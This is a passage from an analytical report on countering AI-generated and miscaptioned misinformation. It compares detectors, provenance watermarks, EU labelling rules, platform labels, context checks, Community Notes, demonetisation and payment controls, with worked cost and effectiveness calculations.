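Detectors became less sensitive as generators improved. RINE detected 75% of the generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, and Gemma 3's detection rate fell from 82% to 62%. False alarm rates hardly changed.

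The specialised detectors and the general models sometimes made different mistakes. All three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the general models caught it, probably because the scene was implausible. The general models missed a synthetic picture of Joe Biden that the specialised detectors caught. Combining them might catch more fakes, but it could also produce more false alarms.

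All six systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better on the same images, but people can still make fakes that newer models miss. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put AI-generated faces, objects and scenes into real videos. They kept only the results that neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify as fake by visual inspection. Because they revised or discarded the others, the study doesn't give a detection rate, but it shows that a small research team could make convincing fakes.

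### Why false alarms matter

If 16.3% of 100 misleading images are generated, as on X, a detector with a sensitivity of 55% and a false alarm rate of 15%, close to GPT-5-mini's results, would catch about nine of the 16 generated images and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 84. This assumes that the false alarm rate is the same for edited images as for miscaptioned ones, because Chrysidis and colleagues measured it only on the latter.

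In general, if a share p of the images is generated, the share of flags that are correct is

correct flags = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

In the example, this is about 42%. The 13 wrongly flagged pictures are real but misleading, so a warning on them may still do some good. Ordinary uploads are a harder case. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 pictures and 100 of them are generated. The detector catches 55 and wrongly flags 1,485 real ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. If having a person check each flag costs $5, the platform pays about $140 for every generated picture it finds, and many of those will be harmless.

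The same software is much more useful to a newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures. If half of those pictures are generated, nearly 80% of the software's flags are correct.

### Provenance marks

Provenance marks make detection easier because the company behind the generator puts a signal in the file. C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition, attaches a signed record. According to OpenAI, the record can include which tool made the file and when. A screenshot, format change or upload can remove the record. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the image, video or audio itself, and the watermark can survive some editing. OpenAI now adds both to images from ChatGPT, so the watermark may still identify an image that has lost its record.

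The marks have become common. Tarre (2026) reports that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (*Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). In October, Kohli (2026) announced a public website where anyone can check a file for marks from Google and its partners (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

In *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Rijo (2026) points out that a clean result doesn't prove a person made the file. Someone may have used a generator from another company or run a freely available model at home, as skilled creators in India did. Google also bars bulk queries, so the website suits a journalist with one suspicious clip better than a researcher with thousands.

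A positive result is much more informative, but it shows only that AI was used in making the file. AFP's fact-checkers found Google's watermark in the picture of the American pilot in Kuwait, although the event it showed was apparently real.

Invisible marks don't help someone scrolling through a feed unless the platform reads them and displays a label. This has become more important since August 2026, when Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI images (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

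### Labelling duties and what platforms do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December, so the requirement now applies to them too. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

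According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), those who use the systems have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes, as well as AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed or edited.

Companies can show that they comply with the law by signing a voluntary code, which asks providers for several layers of marking. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI, which makes Grok, and the image company Midjourney were not on the list. The law still applies to them, but they have to show compliance another way.

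The law's reach over deception campaigns is narrow. The European Commission defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. A real video of an old fire with a false caption is outside this definition. Whether an invented doctor such as "Dr. Isabela Navarro" resembles an existing person is debatable. An anonymous operator who wants to deceive people is also unlikely to obey a labelling requirement. The marking duty on providers is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the deceiver's honesty.

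Platforms' labelling policies differ in how visible the labels are. Science Feedback found that TikTok puts its label on the video itself, YouTube puts it in the description, and Meta can require users to open a menu to see it. X had no dedicated policy on AI-generated content. In the October 2025 sample from six platforms, only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation had a visible label.

The outlet Indicator tested whether platforms label AI content by posting some itself. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In the second, it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

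Incompatible metadata explains some of the failures. The IPTC, a news-industry standards body, dates the second audit to March 2026 and notes that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. The other three platforms apparently weren't reading the type of metadata that Meta used. The EU rules should lead to more content being marked, but the audits took place before the rules applied.

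These figures measure uptake, and low uptake can leave labels with almost no effect. Suppose a label prevents 10% of the harm from a misleading AI image, and a platform labels 14% of such images, as Instagram did. The labels then prevent 1.4% of the harm from misleading AI images. If those images do 16.3% of the harm from all misleading images, the labels prevent about 0.2% of that harm.

### Whether labels change belief

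Labels can describe how an image was made or warn that it might mislead people. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

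| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| First experiment: "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| First experiment: "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| First experiment: "False" | −0.23 |
| Second experiment: AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Second experiment: digitally altered and could mislead | −0.28 |

Every label reduced belief, but the plain "AI-generated" label had the smallest effect in the first experiment. Its effect was statistically different from that of "Manipulated" but not from that of "False". Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Averaged over all labels, willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second.

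The results favour warnings about harm, at least if the aim is to reduce the spread of false claims. A platform can also put such a warning on a miscaptioned photograph. But these warnings take more work than labels based on watermarks, which software can read automatically, because someone has to judge whether a post is misleading.

Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't test whether labelling some images makes people trust unlabelled ones more, because each participant saw only one post. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, the 2025 survey of people in the US and the EU, found signs of this. Participants found false claims with human-made images more credible when AI images were labelled. Labels also reduced belief in true claims that used AI images.

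This side effect could easily outweigh the benefit on a platform where miscaptioned images are common. Suppose all misleading images on X do equal harm and labels reduce the harm from AI images by 10%. If the labels also increased the harm from miscaptioned images by 2.7%, the gain would disappear.

### Context checks

A context check looks for where and when a picture originated, so it works even on real footage, which contains no trace of AI. Fact-checkers do this by hand with a reverse image search, and AI models can now do some of the work.

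*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* uses a system called Sniffer, which compares a picture with its caption and then looks for evidence on the web. Sniffer was right 88.4% of the time on a benchmark of news images with matching or mismatched captions. The best AI-image detector on X scored much lower, at 70%, but Sniffer's benchmark may be easier than real posts.

The paper's main experiment tested how such help affects people. About 2,200 participants in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with false captions. For example, a picture of a 2020 parade in Amish country appeared with the claim that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in 2024. Participants received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot based on Sniffer's method, or no help.

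Only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and the improvement was tiny (Cohen's d = 0.10). All three kinds of help reduced willingness to share false claims by a similarly small amount (d of about 0.12). A week later, none of them still had an advantage. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group that got no help, although the overall decline was only borderline significant.

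The study suggests attaching context to each misleading post instead of expecting people to learn from one lesson. Earlier research that it reviews fits this. An hour of in-person media-literacy training in India didn't measurably improve people's ability to spot misinformation, while people shown fact-checks in four countries still held more accurate beliefs two weeks later. But the experiment gave people help they hadn't asked for, and uptake would be lower if they had to open a chatbot themselves.

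Yu and colleagues' test shows where automated context checks fail. They gave nine AI models 222 misleading videos and let them search the web for related footage. A model got full credit for a video only if it identified every false element in it. GPT-5.5 did best, with 43% of the videos. Its success on individual elements varied widely:

| How the researchers made the video | False elements that GPT-5.5 identified |
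|---|---|
| Combined several real videos to exaggerate or play down an event | 99% |
| Put real footage in a false context | 88% |
| Combined unrelated real videos into an invented story | 82% |
| Cut important parts from one real video | 73% |
| Inserted an AI-generated scene | 17% |
| Added, removed or replaced an object with AI | 14% |
| Replaced a person's face with AI | 11% |

The models could trace reused footage to its original, but generated scenes have no original. They also often misclassified synthetic content as ordinary splicing. The videos were deliberately difficult, so success rates on typical posts could be higher. Most covered subjects such as sport, product reviews and daily life, so the results may not apply to war footage. Still, they suggest that context checks and AI detectors work best on different material. Because miscaptioned media is so common on X, the platform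 would probably benefit more from prioritizing context checks.

### Community Notes

Community Notes can correct a post regardless of how its image was made. The main obstacles are delay and disagreement among raters. In the data from Chrysidis and colleagues, the median time before a misleading image received its first note was between 8.5 and 11.7 hours, depending on the type of media, and was longest for AI-generated images. Raters reached a verdict on about 30% of images of each type.

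X doesn't display notes that are judged unhelpful. Other research that Chrysidis and colleagues cite found that only about 11.5% of proposed notes are published, and that the most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of notes.

Studies seem to conflict on whether notes reduce sharing. In the platform's internal tests during the pilot, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. A later study of the platform-wide launch found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because notes appeared too late.

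Both results can be right. Suppose a visible note reduces later engagement by 30%, 30% of a post's engagement comes after the note appears, and only one in five posts with notes has a visible one. Engagement with all posts with notes then falls by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%, which a study could easily miss. If notes appeared early enough that 80% of engagement came after them, the reduction would be 4.8%. X may therefore gain more from showing notes sooner than from making their wording more persuasive.

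Responding quickly is harder during wars and attacks. Brookings points out that a company can move its own staff to an emergency but can't control how many volunteers turn up. The share of notes that raters find helpful has also declined.

Notes can repeat the errors of the tools their writers use. Grok is the AI system named most often in notes on images, and many notes link to its replies as evidence. Grok has called real videos of Netanyahu fake, and a note that relies on such a reply can spread the mistake to everyone who sees the post.

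### Money, amplification and accounts

A platform can stop paying people who repeatedly post false content, but this works only on those who post for money and would hardly affect a state-backed operation. X does a narrow version of this by suspending users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they post AI war videos without disclosing the use of AI. To find such videos, X relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on notes rated helpful, which Brookings says remain rare.

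Science Feedback's figures suggest that YouTube could demonetise more low-credibility channels, since Facebook seems to pay a much smaller share of them, but they don't measure whether Facebook's approach reduced misinformation. The organisation asked the platforms for data on payments in January 2026 and had received no reply when it published its report. Demonetised channels can still earn money outside the platform, for example by selling supplements.

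Limiting amplification applies more widely, because a platform can recommend an account less often regardless of its media or motive. Repeat offenders are prominent enough for this to matter. Low-credibility accounts made up about 34% of the 50 most viewed accounts on TikTok, 26% on X and 23% on both YouTube and Facebook. A platform could also slow the spread of unconfirmed footage for a few hours after an attack to give note-writers time to catch up.

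True reports would also spread more slowly, sometimes when people urgently need them. Limits on particular accounts would have missed the most-viewed link in the 2021 Facebook study, a Chicago Tribune article about a doctor's death after vaccination, because it came from an established newspaper.

Account checks make it harder to pretend to be many people. Indian fact-checkers noticed that use of ElevenLabs dropped after it began charging $1, which suggests that even a weak link to a real identity deters some users. But checks wouldn't stop the Tehran Times from posting under its own name, or a campaign from hiring an influencer. They can also endanger people who criticise a government anonymously. And a deepfake can defeat a check that asks the user to show a face on camera, so that kind of check needs some form of detection.

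### Stopping the payment

In payment fraud, the victim's employer or bank can check the request through another channel. An employee who receives an unusual request can hang up and call the supposed sender back on a known number. If the clerk at Arup had reached the real chief financial officer this way, the quality of the fake video call wouldn't have mattered. Requiring a second approval for large transfers gives the company another chance to notice the fraud, and a delay gives the bank time to recall the money.

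Such controls can address far more of the harm than voice or video detection can. The FBI labelled $30 million of 2025 business email compromise losses as AI-related, so a perfect detector would have saved at most that amount. A control that stopped a tenth of all business email compromise fraud would have saved $305 million. Even if that label missed nine in ten AI cases, a perfect detector would have saved only about as much as the control.

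The evidence that payment controls work is mostly indirect. For example, UK Finance partly credits payment warnings for the fall in British impersonation losses. The controls do little against investment scams, and a grandparent in a panic may not think to ring back. They also delay some genuine customers, which limits how many payments banks can question.

### Where detection earns its cost

Detection is most valuable when an important decision depends on whether a particular recording is synthetic. A court may have to decide whether an audio confession is real, and a newsroom may have an hour to decide whether to report a politician's "secret" conversation. Both can have an expert analyze the file, and may need to because they can't always find an original for comparison. They would still need other evidence, such as testimony from the people in the recording, because no court should rely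 on a tool that wrongly flags 15% of real images.

An employer or bank that checks faces over video is in a similar position. A warning that a face may be synthetic can prompt an inexpensive second check.

Detection might also help defend real footage against claims that it is fake, but a clean result from an ordinary detector is weak evidence. Suppose half of 100 disputed images are generated. A detector with 55% sensitivity and a 15% false alarm rate would, on average, give clean results for 42.5 of the real images and 22.5 of the fakes. An image with a clean result therefore has about a 65% chance of being real, compared with 50% before the test. False alarms can also discredit real images. Brookings notes that during the Iran war, some open-source investigators used supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images as fake.

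Signed records that a camera attaches to a photograph are better for this purpose because they provide positive evidence of its origin. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed people news previews with and without provenance information about the image. The information made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. A record with a reliable date could also expose old footage with a misleading new caption. These records can't help with photographs that never had one or lost it before reaching viewers, which include much of what witnesses post.

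The case for detection also gets stronger as synthetic media spreads, even if detectors get worse. If RINE's sensitivity had been 75% throughout 2023 and 39% throughout 2025, it would have caught about 1,140 of the AI-generated images in the Community Notes data in 2023 and 2,170 in 2025. The number it missed would have risen much faster, from about 380 to 3,350. A platform might therefore have good reason to buy the detector in 2025, but even more reason not to assume that an unflagged image is real.

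The following table ranks measures by judgement, because comparable figures for cost and effectiveness exist for very few of them.

| Type of campaign | Measures to fund first | Role of AI detection and provenance marks |
|---|---|---|
| False footage of wars and attacks | Context checks, faster notes, temporary limits on amplification | Checking scenes that have no original |
| Misleading videos made for advertising revenue | Demonetisation and limits on repeat offenders | Finding channels that run on invented experts |
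| Covert influence through fake people | Account checks, and editors who verify new writers | Checking profile pictures |
| Misleading political advertisements | Corrections and warnings that the content may mislead | Enforcing disclosure rules |
| A politician's fabricated "secret" recording | Fast verification by newsrooms | High priority, alongside other evidence |
| Impersonation to obtain a payment | Call-backs, second approvals and payment delays | An extra warning |
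| Live impersonation in interviews or account opening | A second identity check through another channel | High priority |
| Claims that real footage is fake | Signed camera records and independent recordings | Signed records help most; a clean detector result helps little |
| Persuasion by chatbot | Rules for developers and investigations of misuse | Almost none for image and video detectors |
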